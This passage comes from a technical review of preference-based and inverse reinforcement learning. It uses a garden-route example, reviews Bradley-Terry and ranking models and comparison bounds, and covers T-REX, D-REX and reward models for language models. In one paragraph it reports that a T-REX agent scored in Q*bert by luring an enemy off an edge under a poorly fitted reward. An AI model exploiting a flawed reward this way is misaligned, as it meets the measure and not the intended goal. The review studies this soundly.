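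Wilson and colleagues' method, which the survey also covers, keeps a probability distribution over policies. A policy becomes more probable if its trajectories are closer to the ones the evaluator preferred than to the ones the evaluator rejected. This requires a measure of distance between trajectories, which is difficult to define when states have many dimensions.

*Preference-Based Policy Iteration* ranks actions instead. From a sampled state, the machine tries each action, then follows its current policy, and compares the resulting trajectories. A classifier for each pair of actions learns which action tends to lead to the preferred trajectory in a given state. In a new state, the machine takes the action with the most votes from the classifiers.

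A fitted utility function lets the machine score trajectories that nobody has seen. But errors in the function can carry over to the policy, because the search in step 4 favours whatever the function overrates.

### A comparison as a constraint

The feature totals Φ(τ) of a trajectory τ are the sum of φ(s, a) over its steps. These totals come from a single recorded trajectory, unlike Abbeel and Ng's feature expectations, so the learner doesn't need the transition probabilities to compute them.

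With u(s, a) = w · φ(s, a), the trajectory utility is w · Φ(τ). If the evaluator prefers τ₁ to τ₂, the weights must satisfy

$$w\cdot\big(\Phi(\tau_1)-\Phi(\tau_2)\big)>0.$$

Each answer thus rules out the weight vectors on one side of a plane through the origin. The vectors that remain after several answers form a cone, and the learner needs a rule for choosing one of them.

Akrour and colleagues used a ranking support vector machine in 2011 and again in *APRIL*. It requires each preferred trajectory to win by a margin of at least 1 and chooses the shortest weight vector that achieves this. Because some answers may be mistaken or contradictory, it allows each comparison i to fall short by an amount ξᵢ, at a price c:

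$$\min_{w,\,\xi}\ \tfrac12\|w\|_2^2+c\sum_i\xi_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\Delta\Phi_i\ \ge\ 1-\xi_i,\quad \xi_i\ge 0.$$

Here ΔΦᵢ is the feature totals of the preferred trajectory minus those of the rejected one. This kind of method separates trajectories that a person has ranked, while Abbeel and Ng's method separates the expert's behavior from all other behavior.

In the garden, suppose the gardener says that A beats B and B beats D. Route A has two steps in mud and B has one on flowers, so the first answer requires *a* − 2*b* ≥ 1. D has four steps in mud, so the second requires 4*b* − *a* ≥ 1. The shortest weights meet both conditions exactly:

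$$a-2b=1,\qquad 4b-a=1.$$

Adding the equations gives 2*b* = 2, so *b* = 1 and *a* = 3, which are the gardener's true penalties. Route C ranks last under these penalties, as it does for the gardener, even though the gardener was never asked about C.

The match is exact only because both true gaps happen to equal the margin of 1. A is worth 1 more than B, and B is worth 1 more than D. If the true penalties were 5 and 2, the gardener would give the same two answers and the learner would still infer 3 and 1, a ratio of 3 instead of the true 2.5. A different margin would rescale both inferred penalties without changing their ratio.

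The solution above holds only if c, the coefficient on constraint violations, is at least 6.5. With c = 1, the procedure violates the first constraint to keep the weights small, and infers penalties of about 0.41 for a flower and 0.35 for mud. These penalties rank B above A, which contradicts the gardener's first answer. Whether this contradiction is an error or a sensible way to treat an unreliable answer depends on how much the learner should trust the gardener.

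### Probabilities instead of margins

Christiano and colleagues modelled the evaluator's mistakes directly. They assumed that the probability of choosing a segment depends on how much better it is:

$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\frac{e^{U(\tau_1)}}{e^{U(\tau_1)}+e^{U(\tau_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(U(\tau_1)-U(\tau_2))}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, introduced in 1952 for paired comparisons. Chess ratings are similar in that the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Under the gardener's true penalties, A is preferred to B with probability 0.73, and to C with probability above 0.999.

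The learner chooses the utility that makes the observed answers most probable, which means minimizing the sum of −log P over the answers. If the evaluator calls two segments equally good, the method counts it as half an answer for each. The step utility can be any function trainable by gradient descent. Christiano and colleagues used a neural network, so they didn't have to design features by hand.

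In the garden, the two answers alone don't determine the size of the weights. Doubling the penalties to 6 and 2 raises the probability of each answer from 0.73 to 0.88, and doubling them again raises it further. To determine the size, the learner needs either a penalty on large weights or some inconsistent answers. If the gardener chose A over B in 73 of 100 trials, the best estimate of the utility gap between them would be log(73/27), or about 1. Under this model, the rate of inconsistent answers indicates how much better one trajectory is than the other.

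The model also assumes that people almost never get easy comparisons wrong, but an inattentive evaluator can press the wrong key even on an easy one. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that an answer is random. This reduces the amount that a mistaken vote for C over A adds to the loss from about 7 to about 3, so a single mistake changes the weights less.

Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, kept track of the remaining uncertainty as well. They began with a bell-shaped prior distribution centred on zero weights and used Bayes' rule to update it. With n answers, each answer contributes the factor

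$$\frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathbf 1[d>0]+\frac1n\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-md}},\qquad d=w\cdot\Delta\Phi.$$

The first term rewards getting the answer right, by however small a margin. The second grows with the margin, and m sets how quickly. The terms are weighted so that satisfying one more answer counts for more than widening the margins on the others. With the two garden answers and m = 1, penalties of 3 and 1 have a likelihood of about 0.75, while penalties of 1 and 1, which get the first answer wrong, have a likelihood of about 0.13.

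The resulting distribution has no simple formula, so the method draws 100,000 samples from it after an equally long warm-up. The planner can then use either the most likely sample or the average of all the samples. The utility is linear in the weights, so averaging the weights also averages the utility.

The same paper also adapts Ng and Russell's linear program as an alternative that takes less computation. The program limits each weight to between −1 and 1 and adds up the margins, counting negative ones double. On the two garden answers, it gives a flower penalty of 1 and allows any mud penalty between 0.5 and 1. None of these solutions puts A strictly above B, because a wide margin on the second answer makes up for failing the first. The program nonetheless did well in the paper's experiments, which used more answers.

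### Which step made the difference?

An evaluator who prefers trajectory B to trajectory D doesn't say which of D's steps made it worse. Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, called the credit assignment problem, when a reward arrives only at the end of a game.

A step utility solves this problem by sharing weights across trajectories. The answer about B and D shows only that four muddy steps are worse than one step on flowers, but the penalty for mud is the same everywhere, so later answers about other muddy routes also help to estimate it. If every square of the garden had a separate weight, an answer would constrain only the weights of squares that one of the two routes crossed, and the learner would need many more comparisons.

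Other methods divide the credit for a preference among the steps of a trajectory, or leave that task to the evaluator. The 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues describes a method that finds states occurring in both trajectories and estimates the probability that the action taken there caused the preference. A later version assumes that every time step contributed equally. This assumption reduces the number of answers needed but is false in many tasks. In methods that learn the long-term value of states, the evaluator compares states directly and so has to judge what will probably happen next.

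When trajectories are shorter, fewer steps could explain a preference between them. Christiano and colleagues compared short clips with single frames on the robotics tasks and found that learning from single frames took far more comparisons to reach the same result. Longer clips were more informative per comparison but less informative per frame. People took some time to understand any clip, and beyond that the time they needed grew with its length. The researchers chose the shortest clips for which this initial time no longer dominated the total.

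Clips cut from the middle of a game also start in different situations. The evaluator may prefer a clip because the machine started in a better situation, even if it acted worse. According to the 2017 survey, no known algorithm could handle trajectories with different starting states. Christiano and colleagues compared such clips and reported that their method still worked. A step utility can account for some of the difference in starting states because it scores states as well as actions.

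Discounting also affects credit assignment, though most of these methods add up a trajectory without it. If the evaluator weighs all steps equally but the learner discounts later ones, the learner will overestimate the penalty for anything that tends to happen late. Wirth and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.98 in their 2016 formula for feature totals, but their simulated evaluator compared undiscounted sums. If the formula is applied as written, the last step of a 50-step trajectory gets 37% of the weight of the first, so the model and the evaluator would not quite match.

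### The experiments from 2011 to 2017

Most of the early experiments used a programmed rule in place of a person. This made them repeatable, but it left out the errors a tired or confused person might make.

| Study | Tasks | Evaluator | Feedback | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akrour and colleagues, 2011 | Robot in a maze, two robots exploring together | Programmed rule | 39 ranked demonstrations in the maze | Direct search needed 140 |
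| Akrour and colleagues, 2012 | Cancer treatment, mountain car | Programmed rule | About 15 comparisons | Caught up with inverse reinforcement learning |
| Wirth and colleagues, 2016 | Gridworld, bicycle, pendulum, acrobot | Programmed rule | One comparison per round, after two in the first | Linear program did well throughout |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Eight robotics tasks, seven Atari games | People | 700 per robotics task, 5,500 per game | Near reward-based training in robotics, mixed in Atari |

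The 2011 maze experiment tested whether fitting a utility function reduces the number of demonstrations the evaluator has to judge. A simulated robot had to reach the far end of a maze where many places looked the same to its eight infrared sensors. The fitted utility filtered out poor candidate policies before the evaluator saw them, so the evaluator judged only 39 demonstrations. A similar search that asked the evaluator about every candidate needed 140. In the two-robot task, the fitted utility reduced the number of demonstrations about tenfold. The evaluator ranked each new demonstration against the earlier ones, so the number of pairwise constraints was much higher than the number of demonstrations.

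Akrour and colleagues also tried fitting the utility to the robot controller's 121 parameters instead of to the robot's behaviour. The learner made hardly any progress, because a tiny change to the controller could send the robot the other way around an obstacle. Comparisons are easy to generalize only if trajectories that look similar to the evaluator also have similar features.

In *APRIL*, the cancer task was to choose a drug dose each month for a year. The simulated evaluator preferred the treatment with the lowest sum of tumour size and toxicity at the end. Inverse reinforcement learning, which started from an expert's trajectory, found the best policy in its second round on this task and needed about seven rounds on mountain car, where an underpowered car must get up a hill. The preference learner needed about 15 rounds on both tasks, but each round used a single yes-or-no answer and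 nobody had to know how to do the task.

Wirth and colleagues removed the need for a model of the environment. On the acrobot, a two-jointed pendulum that must swing itself up, their linear program reached a median return of −211 after 15 rounds, compared with −385 for an earlier preference method. The main alternative was their own Bayesian sampler, which did better in the later stages of the pendulum task when it used the most likely weights, and about as well on the bicycle task when it used the average weights. But the sampler took 80 to 150 seconds per fit, while the linear program took less than a tenth of a second. The simulated answers contained no errors, so the experiments didn't test the Bayesian method on the noisy answers it was designed for.

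Christiano and colleagues had human contractors compare clips after reading one or two sentences about each task. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of the contractors' time. On most of the simulated robots, 700 human answers ranged from half as useful as 700 perfect answers to equally useful. The exception was a four-legged robot, on which the human answers were more useful, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

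The Atari results varied more. In the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, and the agent trained on their feedback did better than one trained on the game's own score. In Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in under an hour. Nobody had a reward function for backflips, so this was closer to the intended use than the benchmark tasks. But each result with human feedback came from a single run, and the researchers gave the feedback for the backflips and for two of the benchmark robots.

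### How many comparisons are enough?

The experiments show that a few hundred answers can suffice, but they don't guarantee it for a new task. Xu, Wang and colleagues, in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, proved the first general bounds in 2020. They consider a task with |S| states, |A| actions and H steps, where the total reward lies between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, their method finds a policy within ε of the best after

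$$O\!\left(\frac{H^2|S||A|}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{|S|}{\delta}\right)$$

comparisons. Any method needs at least on the order of |S||A|/ε², so the result is close to optimal except for its dependence on H.

The method works backwards from the last step and never fits a utility function. At each state of the last step, it compares the available actions until it finds a good one. It then moves one step earlier and tries each action there, followed by the actions it has already chosen for the later steps. If the machine can't start from an arbitrary state, it also has to learn how to reach each one. That takes many more steps in the environment, but the number of comparisons stays of the same order.

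For a small garden with 25 squares, four actions and five steps, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 1.5 million comparisons before any constant factor, far more than the experiments used. The bound covers the worst case, in which every state and action may have an unrelated reward, so it doesn't account for generalization through features or a neural network.

The proof also needs an assumption about the evaluator. Suppose one policy earns 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, while another always earns 0.01. The first earns ten times as much on average, but an evaluator who always picks the better trajectory will choose the second policy's trajectory nine times out of ten. Xu and colleagues show that such an evaluator's preferences among three policies can form a cycle. They therefore assume that the evaluator prefers the better policy's trajectory with a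 probability that exceeds one half by an amount at least proportional to that policy's advantage in average reward.

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) uses a fitted reward, and its bound depends on how complex that reward is. The method sits between an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and the evaluator, and keeps all the reward functions that remain plausible. When the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory, the method checks whether these functions nearly agree. If they do, it returns a reward without consulting the evaluator. Otherwise, the evaluator compares the trajectory with a fixed reference several times. The method then estimates the difference in reward from the proportion of wins and discards the functions that don't fit.

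The number of comparisons is then at most about

$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2 g^2},$$

leaving out logarithms. Here d measures the complexity of the class of reward functions and is roughly the number of features if the reward is linear. The tolerance g is the error in the rewards that the reinforcement learning algorithm can withstand. The bound doesn't grow with the amount of practice the algorithm needs. A machine might play a million games, but the evaluator only has to help until the reward is clear.

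The remaining term, α, is the smallest slope of the curve that turns a difference in utility into a probability of choice. With the logistic curve, this slope is about 0.2 for a utility difference of 1, about 0.007 for a difference of 5, and about two billionths for a difference of 20. If trajectories can differ that much, the bound becomes useless. The evaluator will almost always choose the better trajectory, so it is very hard to tell from the proportion of wins how much better it is. This is a reason to compare trajectories of similar quality, or short segments whose totals can't differ by much.

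If the evaluator never errs, the slope is zero, and Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can then be impossible to identify, however many answers the learner receives. With the policies in Xu and colleagues' example, perfect answers establish that 1 is better than 0.01 and that 0.01 is better than nothing, but not whether a 10% chance of 1 is better than a certain 0.01.

### Whole responses and single tokens

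Wang and colleagues contrast their method with a simpler one that fits the complete reward function before reinforcement learning begins, citing Ouyang and colleagues' 2022 work on language models as an example. The simpler method requires good data from the start, since an untrained machine may never produce the behaviour the evaluator needs to see. But a language model already trained on a large body of text can produce sensible responses for the evaluator to compare.

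For a language model, the prompt is the starting state and the response is the trajectory. Each action adds one token, which is a word or part of a word. The standard reward model takes the prompt and the complete response and gives them a single score. Fitting applies the logistic loss to the difference between the scores of two responses. The model thus learns a utility for the whole trajectory without needing to divide it among the tokens.

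During reinforcement learning, the model usually receives the score only at the last token. Earlier tokens receive at most a small penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour. The training algorithm still has to assign credit among the tokens, but it does this while improving the policy rather than while fitting the utility.

The score is formally also a stationary step utility, because the state at each token contains all the text so far. But assuming stationarity rules out almost nothing when the step utility can depend on everything earlier. It is a stronger assumption in robotics, where the state leaves out most of the past.

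Some language-model methods score parts of a response. Direct preference optimization trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It scores a response by how much more probable the response is under the trained model than under the original one. On a logarithmic scale, this score is a sum with one term per token. The evaluator compared only whole responses, so these terms come from the fit, not from anyone judging individual tokens. Process reward models score each step of a chain of reasoning, often using labels that people or other models have given to individual steps.

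## What do comparisons of suboptimal behaviour add to demonstrations?

A demonstration shows what an expert chose, but it doesn't rank the options the expert passed over. A learner may need that ranking, for instance if it can't do what the expert did and must choose among worse options.

### Who acts and who judges

Inverse reinforcement learning relies on trajectories from the expert, while a preference learner usually produces its own and can keep requesting comparisons of new ones. Wirth and Fürnkranz place preference learning between ordinary reinforcement learning and apprenticeship learning. The learner encounters both good and poor behaviour, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but receives no numerical value for either.

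Some methods fall between demonstrations and comparisons. People record demonstrations of varying quality, and someone ranks them before learning starts.

| | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Ranked demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces the trajectories? | The expert | Usually the learner | Demonstrators of any skill |
| What does the person state? | Nothing | Which of two is better | An order from worst to best |
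| Can the learner ask for more? | No | Yes | Usually not |

### A demonstration as a set of implicit comparisons

Wirth and Fürnkranz's reading of a demonstration as an implicit preference over all other behaviour is slightly too strong, since the expert may have chosen between equals. A more cautious reading is that the demonstrated trajectory is at least as good as every alternative. If the expert demonstrates τ_E, then

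$$U(\tau_E)\ \ge\ U(\tau)\quad\text{for every available trajectory }\tau.$$

A preference learner uses inequalities of the same kind, but in inverse reinforcement learning the demonstrated trajectory is always the preferred one. On this reading, inverse reinforcement learning is a special case of preference learning, with a restricted set of comparisons. The 2013 survey also makes the connection in the other direction, describing fitting a utility function to preferences as "preference-based inverse reinforcement learning" and ranking policies without a utility function as preference-based apprenticeship learning.

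When chance affects the outcome, the demonstrated trajectory may not be the one the expert preferred. A gardener who slips off a dry path into the flowers has not shown a preference for trampling them. The expert chooses a policy, so the inequality should compare the expected utility of that policy with that of other policies. It also covers only the alternatives the expert knew about, since a gardener who has never noticed route B hasn't rejected it. An explicit comparison avoids this last problem because the evaluator sees both trajectories.

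Two board-game programs in the survey by Wirth and colleagues show the difference. An Othello program learned by assuming that each move a player made was better than the moves the player didn't make. A chess program learned from annotated games, in which experts had also marked some unplayed moves as dubious, mistaken or losing. The annotations therefore rank bad moves against each other, which a game record alone can't do.

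### One comparison in the garden

The four garden routes are worth −2*b* (A), −*a* (B), −3*a* (C) and −4*b* (D), where *a* and *b* are the penalties for flowers and mud. The gardener's demonstration of A implies only that

$$a\ \ge\ 2b\ \ge\ 0.$$

The gardener then watches the robot take B and D, and prefers B. This means *a* is less than 4*b*, so the ratio *a*/*b* is at least 2 and less than 4. The true ratio is 3. This preference also rules out penalties of zero, under which B and D would tie. If the gardener adds that D is better than C, this gives the learner no new information, because it implies only that the ratio is above 4/3.

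The gardener's answer about B and D matters if someone closes route A. The demonstration fits penalties of 3 and 1, which make B the best remaining route, but also penalties of 5 and 1, which make D the best. From this demonstration, Abbeel and Ng's method inferred a penalty ratio of exactly 4, so B and D tied. With the gardener's comparison, the learner can choose B.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives an even simpler case, in which someone has three options and always picks the first. Any reward function that ranks the first option highest fits this behaviour, however it ranks the other two.

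However, comparisons between inferior routes can't replace the demonstration. If the learner knew only that B beats D and D beats C, the ratio could be anywhere between 4/3 and 4. That range includes 1.5, which the demonstration rules out because B would then be the best route in the garden, ahead of A.

A second demonstration could also have ranked B and D. If the gardener had to cross while A was closed, they would take B, which implies that *a* is at most 4*b*. Demonstrations can therefore rank inferior options if the surroundings change, but someone has to arrange the change and the expert has to perform again.

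### Can inverse reinforcement learning beat its expert?

An inverse reinforcement learning method that treats some of the expert's behaviour as mistakes can infer what the expert was trying to do and then do it better. Wirth and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that, because the learner can't get feedback on new trajectories, inverse reinforcement learning "can not improve upon the expert demonstrations". Their claim is roughly right for methods that match feature expectations, such as Abbeel and Ng's, which aim only to perform about as well as the expert. But their survey also mentions methods that allow for suboptimal demonstrations.

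These methods need a model of how the expert goes wrong. A common one is the softmax model, which makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones:

$$P(\text{route }i)=\frac{e^{\eta U_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta U_j}}.$$

The number η measures the expert's reliability. At zero the expert chooses at random, and when η is large the expert almost always chooses the best route. In a task with many decisions, the model applies to each action, with U replaced by the expected total from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards.

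Suppose η is 1 and the gardener crosses the garden 1,000 times. The model predicts about 665 crossings by A, 245 by B, 90 by D and one by C. As with repeated comparisons, the logarithm of the ratio of two counts gives the difference in utility. So A is worth 1 more than B, and B is worth 1 more than D, which again gives *a* = 3 and *b* = 1. If the learner didn't know η, it could still recover the ratio of *a* to *b*, which is 3.

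The gardener's crossings have an average utility of about −2.43, and a learner that matches the gardener's feature expectations gets the same average. A learner that plans with the inferred penalties takes A every time and gets −2, so it does better than the gardener without any comparisons.

The result depends on what the learner assumes about the gardener's mistakes. If the muddy route starts at the back door, the gardener might take D more often than B out of convenience, and the learner would wrongly infer that D is better. An evaluator who compares B and D directly can give the right answer regardless of which door the gardener uses.

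### Three models of an imperfect expert

*Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, starts with a prior distribution over reward functions and updates it with the demonstrations. As Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis present the method, it scores each reward function by its prior probability times

$$\exp\Big(\eta\sum_t Q^*(s_t,a_t)\Big),$$

where Q\*(s, a) is the expected total from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Unlike the softmax formula, this expression doesn't divide by the values of the other actions. A reward function that rates every action highly can therefore score well unless the prior counts against it. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis call the choice ad hoc and consider it probably the method's weakest point.

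*Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning* chooses the most random of the many patterns of behaviour that match the demonstrations' average features. In the garden, this gives the softmax model again, with penalties of 3 and 1. If the robot follows the fitted pattern, it repeats the gardener's mistakes at the same rate. It improves on the gardener only if it uses the fitted penalties to plan. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis point out that the maximum-entropy guarantee keeps the learned policy close to the demonstrator's, so the learner will almost certainly not perform much better or worse.

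Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's own method uses the softmax model with prior distributions on both the reward function and η, the expert's reliability. It repeatedly proposes values for both, works out how such an expert would act, and tends to keep the proposals that predict the observed actions well. It therefore estimates the expert's reliability as well as the reward function.

They tested it on randomly generated decision problems and on random mazes where a move succeeded 70% of the time, averaging the results over 100 environments of each type. A simulated demonstrator acted according to the softmax model, and every method learned from the same demonstrations. The researchers measured how far each learned policy fell short of the best possible one by the demonstrator's standard.

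The simpler of their two algorithms consistently beat the demonstrator, even when the demonstrator was close to optimal. The other, which also estimates the sequence of rewards the demonstrator received, beat the demonstrator only sometimes. Syed and Schapire's method stayed close to the demonstrator's performance but never exceeded it. On average, Ng and Russell's linear program and Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning did not improve on the demonstrator, and they were often significantly worse.

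These experiments refute the claim that inverse reinforcement learning can't outperform the expert it learns from. But the conditions favoured the new method, since the demonstrator made exactly the kind of mistakes the method assumes. The experiments don't show how well the method would work with people, who have habits and misconceptions as well as random lapses.

### T-REX: learning from ranked failures

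In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) used a ranking of demonstrations instead of a model of mistakes. They distinguish a reward function that "justifies" the demonstrations from one that "explains" why some are better than others. Their method, T-REX, infers the second kind, so it doesn't require any of the demonstrations to be good.

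T-REX trains a neural network to assign a reward to each state so that higher-ranked trajectories have higher total reward, using the same logistic loss as Christiano and colleagues. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then finds a policy for that reward. The person ranks the demonstrations in advance and answers no questions during training.

In the Atari experiments, the researchers used 12 demonstrations per game, which make only 66 pairs. To get more training data, they cut short segments out of the demonstrations and assumed that a segment from a better demonstration was better than one from a worse demonstration. For most games this gave 6,000 pairs. The segment from the better demonstration never started earlier than the other one, which pushed the network towards giving higher rewards as the game progressed. Both choices add assumptions that the ranking doesn't support.

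The demonstrations came from a partly trained program, and the researchers ranked them by the game's true score. They compared T-REX with two imitation methods: one that copies behaviour from observations, and generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy whose behaviour a classifier can't tell from the demonstrator's.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Copying from observations | GAIL |
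|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 568 | 355.5 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 13 | 0.28 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 8 | 0.28 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | −21 | −21 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 150 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 88 | 370.2 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. The imitation methods never beat the best demonstration, but they did not receive the ranking. The table therefore shows how much the ranking helped, not which method uses the same information best. The scores are also the best of three training runs.

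A high score doesn't mean that T-REX recovered the right reward. In Q\*bert, the learned reward predicted the true score poorly, but the policy learned to score points by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games over winning, and in Hero, the policy scored zero.

T-REX clearly outperformed the demonstrations with two of three simulated robots that had to move forward as fast as possible. With the third, a four-legged one, it did worse than the demonstrator in one of two tests.

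Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX with less reliable rankings. On one of the robots, it still performed well with about 15% of the pairs in the wrong order. For the Atari games, they asked online workers to compare videos of the demonstrations, collected six answers for each pair and used the most common one. These comparisons were only 63% to 88% accurate, depending on the game, but T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. With demonstrations from novice human players, ranked by true score, it beat the best human demonstration in three of five games.

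### D-REX: rankings without an evaluator

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced D-REX, which doesn't need a person to rank the demonstrations. D-REX first trains a policy to copy the demonstrator. It then generates trajectories from that policy with increasing amounts of random noise, and ranks the less noisy ones higher. The remaining steps are the same as in T-REX.

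D-REX requires the demonstrator to be better than random, and more noise to make the behaviour worse. A feature that becomes more common with noise gets a lower reward, and one that becomes less common a higher one. If random steps lead the robot into the flowers more often, D-REX will give flowers a low reward. But if the gardener always keeps to the left of the path out of habit, noise makes that less common, and D-REX may give the left side a high reward. An evaluator could say that the side doesn't matter.

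The researchers report that D-REX outperformed standard imitation methods on simulated robots and Atari games, and could significantly surpass the demonstrator. They also give a condition under which a learner is certain to beat the demonstrator on average:

$$J^*-J_D\ >\ \epsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is the gap between the best possible performance, J\*, and the demonstrator's, J_D. On the right, ε_Φ is the largest difference between the learned policy's feature expectations and those of the best policy. The last term allows for errors in the learned reward, which can add up over a long trajectory as they do in Abbeel and Ng's method. With γ = 0.99 and a largest error of 0.01, this term is 2, so the condition holds only if the demonstrator falls short of the best possible discounted total by more than 2. The condition is therefore easier to meet with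 a poor demonstrator.

Their paper also proves more generally that a reward function can make the expert's behaviour optimal and still rate two other policies equally, even though one is much worse than the other, as in the tie between B and D.

### Demonstrations and comparisons together

Since demonstrations indicate good behaviour and comparisons can rank other behaviour, several researchers have combined them. In 2017, Wirth and colleagues listed this combination as an open research question and suggested using inverse reinforcement learning to get an initial utility function, then refining it with preferences.

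A method by Jain and colleagues gets both comparisons and demonstrations from the same person. A simulated robot arm proposes several ways to do a task, such as moving a glass of water past a laptop. The user can pick the best proposal or supply a new trajectory, which the method ranks above all of the robot's own. The new trajectory only has to improve on the robot's attempts, so the user doesn't need to be an expert. The researchers tested the method on 35 tasks. After 20 rounds in which users only picked the best of five trajectories, its top choices scored between 0.78 and 0.93 on a measure where 1 is perfect.

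In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues combined demonstrations with active preference learning to play Atari games. They used the demonstrations partly to train the policy directly, with a loss that pushes the estimated value of the demonstrator's actions above that of the alternatives. In their T-REX paper, Brown and colleagues argue that this loss ties the learner to the demonstrator, and report that the method often performed significantly worse than the demonstrator despite thousands of comparisons. Brown and colleagues were presenting a competing method, but their objection is plausible because the loss turns the demonstrator's mistakes into implicit preferences, which may contradict the evaluator's explicit ones.

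A later method, preference-aided imitation learning (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Imitating the Imperfect*), handles the conflict differently. It learns a reward from human comparisons and uses it to weight each demonstration. It also adds good trajectories that the learner generated itself.

Pan and colleagues designed their method to use almost no comparisons. It learns from several demonstrators of unknown skill. The model assumes that all of them mix the same optimal policy and the same suboptimal policy, in different proportions. A classifier learns to predict which demonstrator produced each step, and the method uses these predictions to estimate the proportions and the probability that a given step is optimal.

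For example, suppose one gardener takes route A on 80% of crossings and B on the rest, and another takes A on 30%. The difference in proportions distinguishes A from B, but it doesn't show which route is good, because the first gardener could be skilled or unusually bad. The method therefore needs at least one answer from an expert to settle this.

The method was tested on simulated control tasks, in one case with demonstrators who behaved optimally only 5% to 15% of the time. It reportedly outperformed the alternatives and did about as well as methods that learned only from the optimal part of the data. But the model only divides behaviour into optimal and suboptimal. If the optimal policy always takes A, then B and D are both suboptimal, and the method has no basis for choosing between them when A is closed.

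### Comparisons for meanings, demonstrations for weights

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues want to learn how people trade off values such as efficiency and sustainability. They model each person's utility as a weighted sum of reward functions, one for each value. They learn the reward functions from comparisons and each person's weights from demonstrations.

The method learns the reward functions from comparisons because the best route for a single value may not be the best once the values are combined. The reward function for efficiency must therefore also be accurate for routes that aren't the most efficient, and must show how much more efficient one route is than another. In the paper's example, a city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability values the city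 route at −5.6 and the motorway at −5.4, and so takes the motorway even though it is slower. Someone who knew only which route was better for each value could not predict this. The comparisons therefore record how strongly one route is preferred, as well as which one.

The researchers tested the approach in two simulations. In the first, a firefighter balances professionalism against saving as many lives as possible. In the second, drivers choose routes through part of Shanghai's road network and care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The method learned from 10,000 comparisons per value in the first simulation and 7,000 in the second. The learned reward functions ranked random pairs of trajectories correctly more than 98% of the time in the first simulation and every time in the second, whatever weights the researchers used to combine the values.

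The weights inferred from demonstrations were almost exactly right for the firefighters. For the drivers, the learned policies produced the same routes as the originals, but some of the weights were wrong. One simulated driver had weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, but the method inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Roads that save fuel also tend to save time, so different weights can lead to the same route.

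The learner inferred the weights from demonstrations alone, and with them it ranked 95% of random pairs of routes as this driver would. Most of the other 5% are comparisons that the demonstrations could not settle, and the driver's answers to some of them would have helped to correct the weights.

The data were much better than people could provide, because the simulated evaluators gave the exact degree of each preference and the learner had access to the drivers' complete policies rather than a limited number of trips. The researchers suggest that people could rate each trajectory on a scale instead. Wirth and colleagues doubt whether people can report this extra detail reliably.

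### What comparisons cost

The answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one bit of information. In the garden, the question about B and D comes close to this limit. If all the angles of the weight vector that fit the demonstration are about equally likely, 53% of the possible penalty ratios favour D and 47% favour B. The question about D and C would give no information, because the learner can already predict the answer. A demonstration of A implies three comparisons at once, although the one with C is redundant here.

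The number of comparisons needed can be large. Wirth and colleagues report that 5 to 40 were typically enough for simple test problems, but the chess program needed 2.12 million for its best results, even though its utility function had only 15 features. Obtaining that many was practical because the annotated games already existed.

People also find it hard to rank two trajectories that are almost equally good, and their answers may be little better than guesses. The most useful questions are those where the learner is unsure of the answer but the evaluator isn't.

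The learner also has to find trajectories worth comparing. According to Wirth and colleagues, these should differ enough from earlier ones to be informative but stay close enough to optimal to be useful. Most methods in their survey rely on random variation in the policy to find them. A robot that starts by moving at random through a large garden may trample the flowers on every attempt, so the evaluator never compares a good route with a better one. A demonstration can give the robot a better route to start from.

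Some trajectories are also too dangerous to try. For the robot to learn from comparisons that a certain movement breaks its arm, someone has to see the movement first, at least in a simulator. Wirth and colleagues noted in 2017 that preference-based methods could not yet limit how badly the robot might behave in the worst case. They suggested giving more weight to preferences about risky trajectories.

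## How closely does each kind of data determine the utility?

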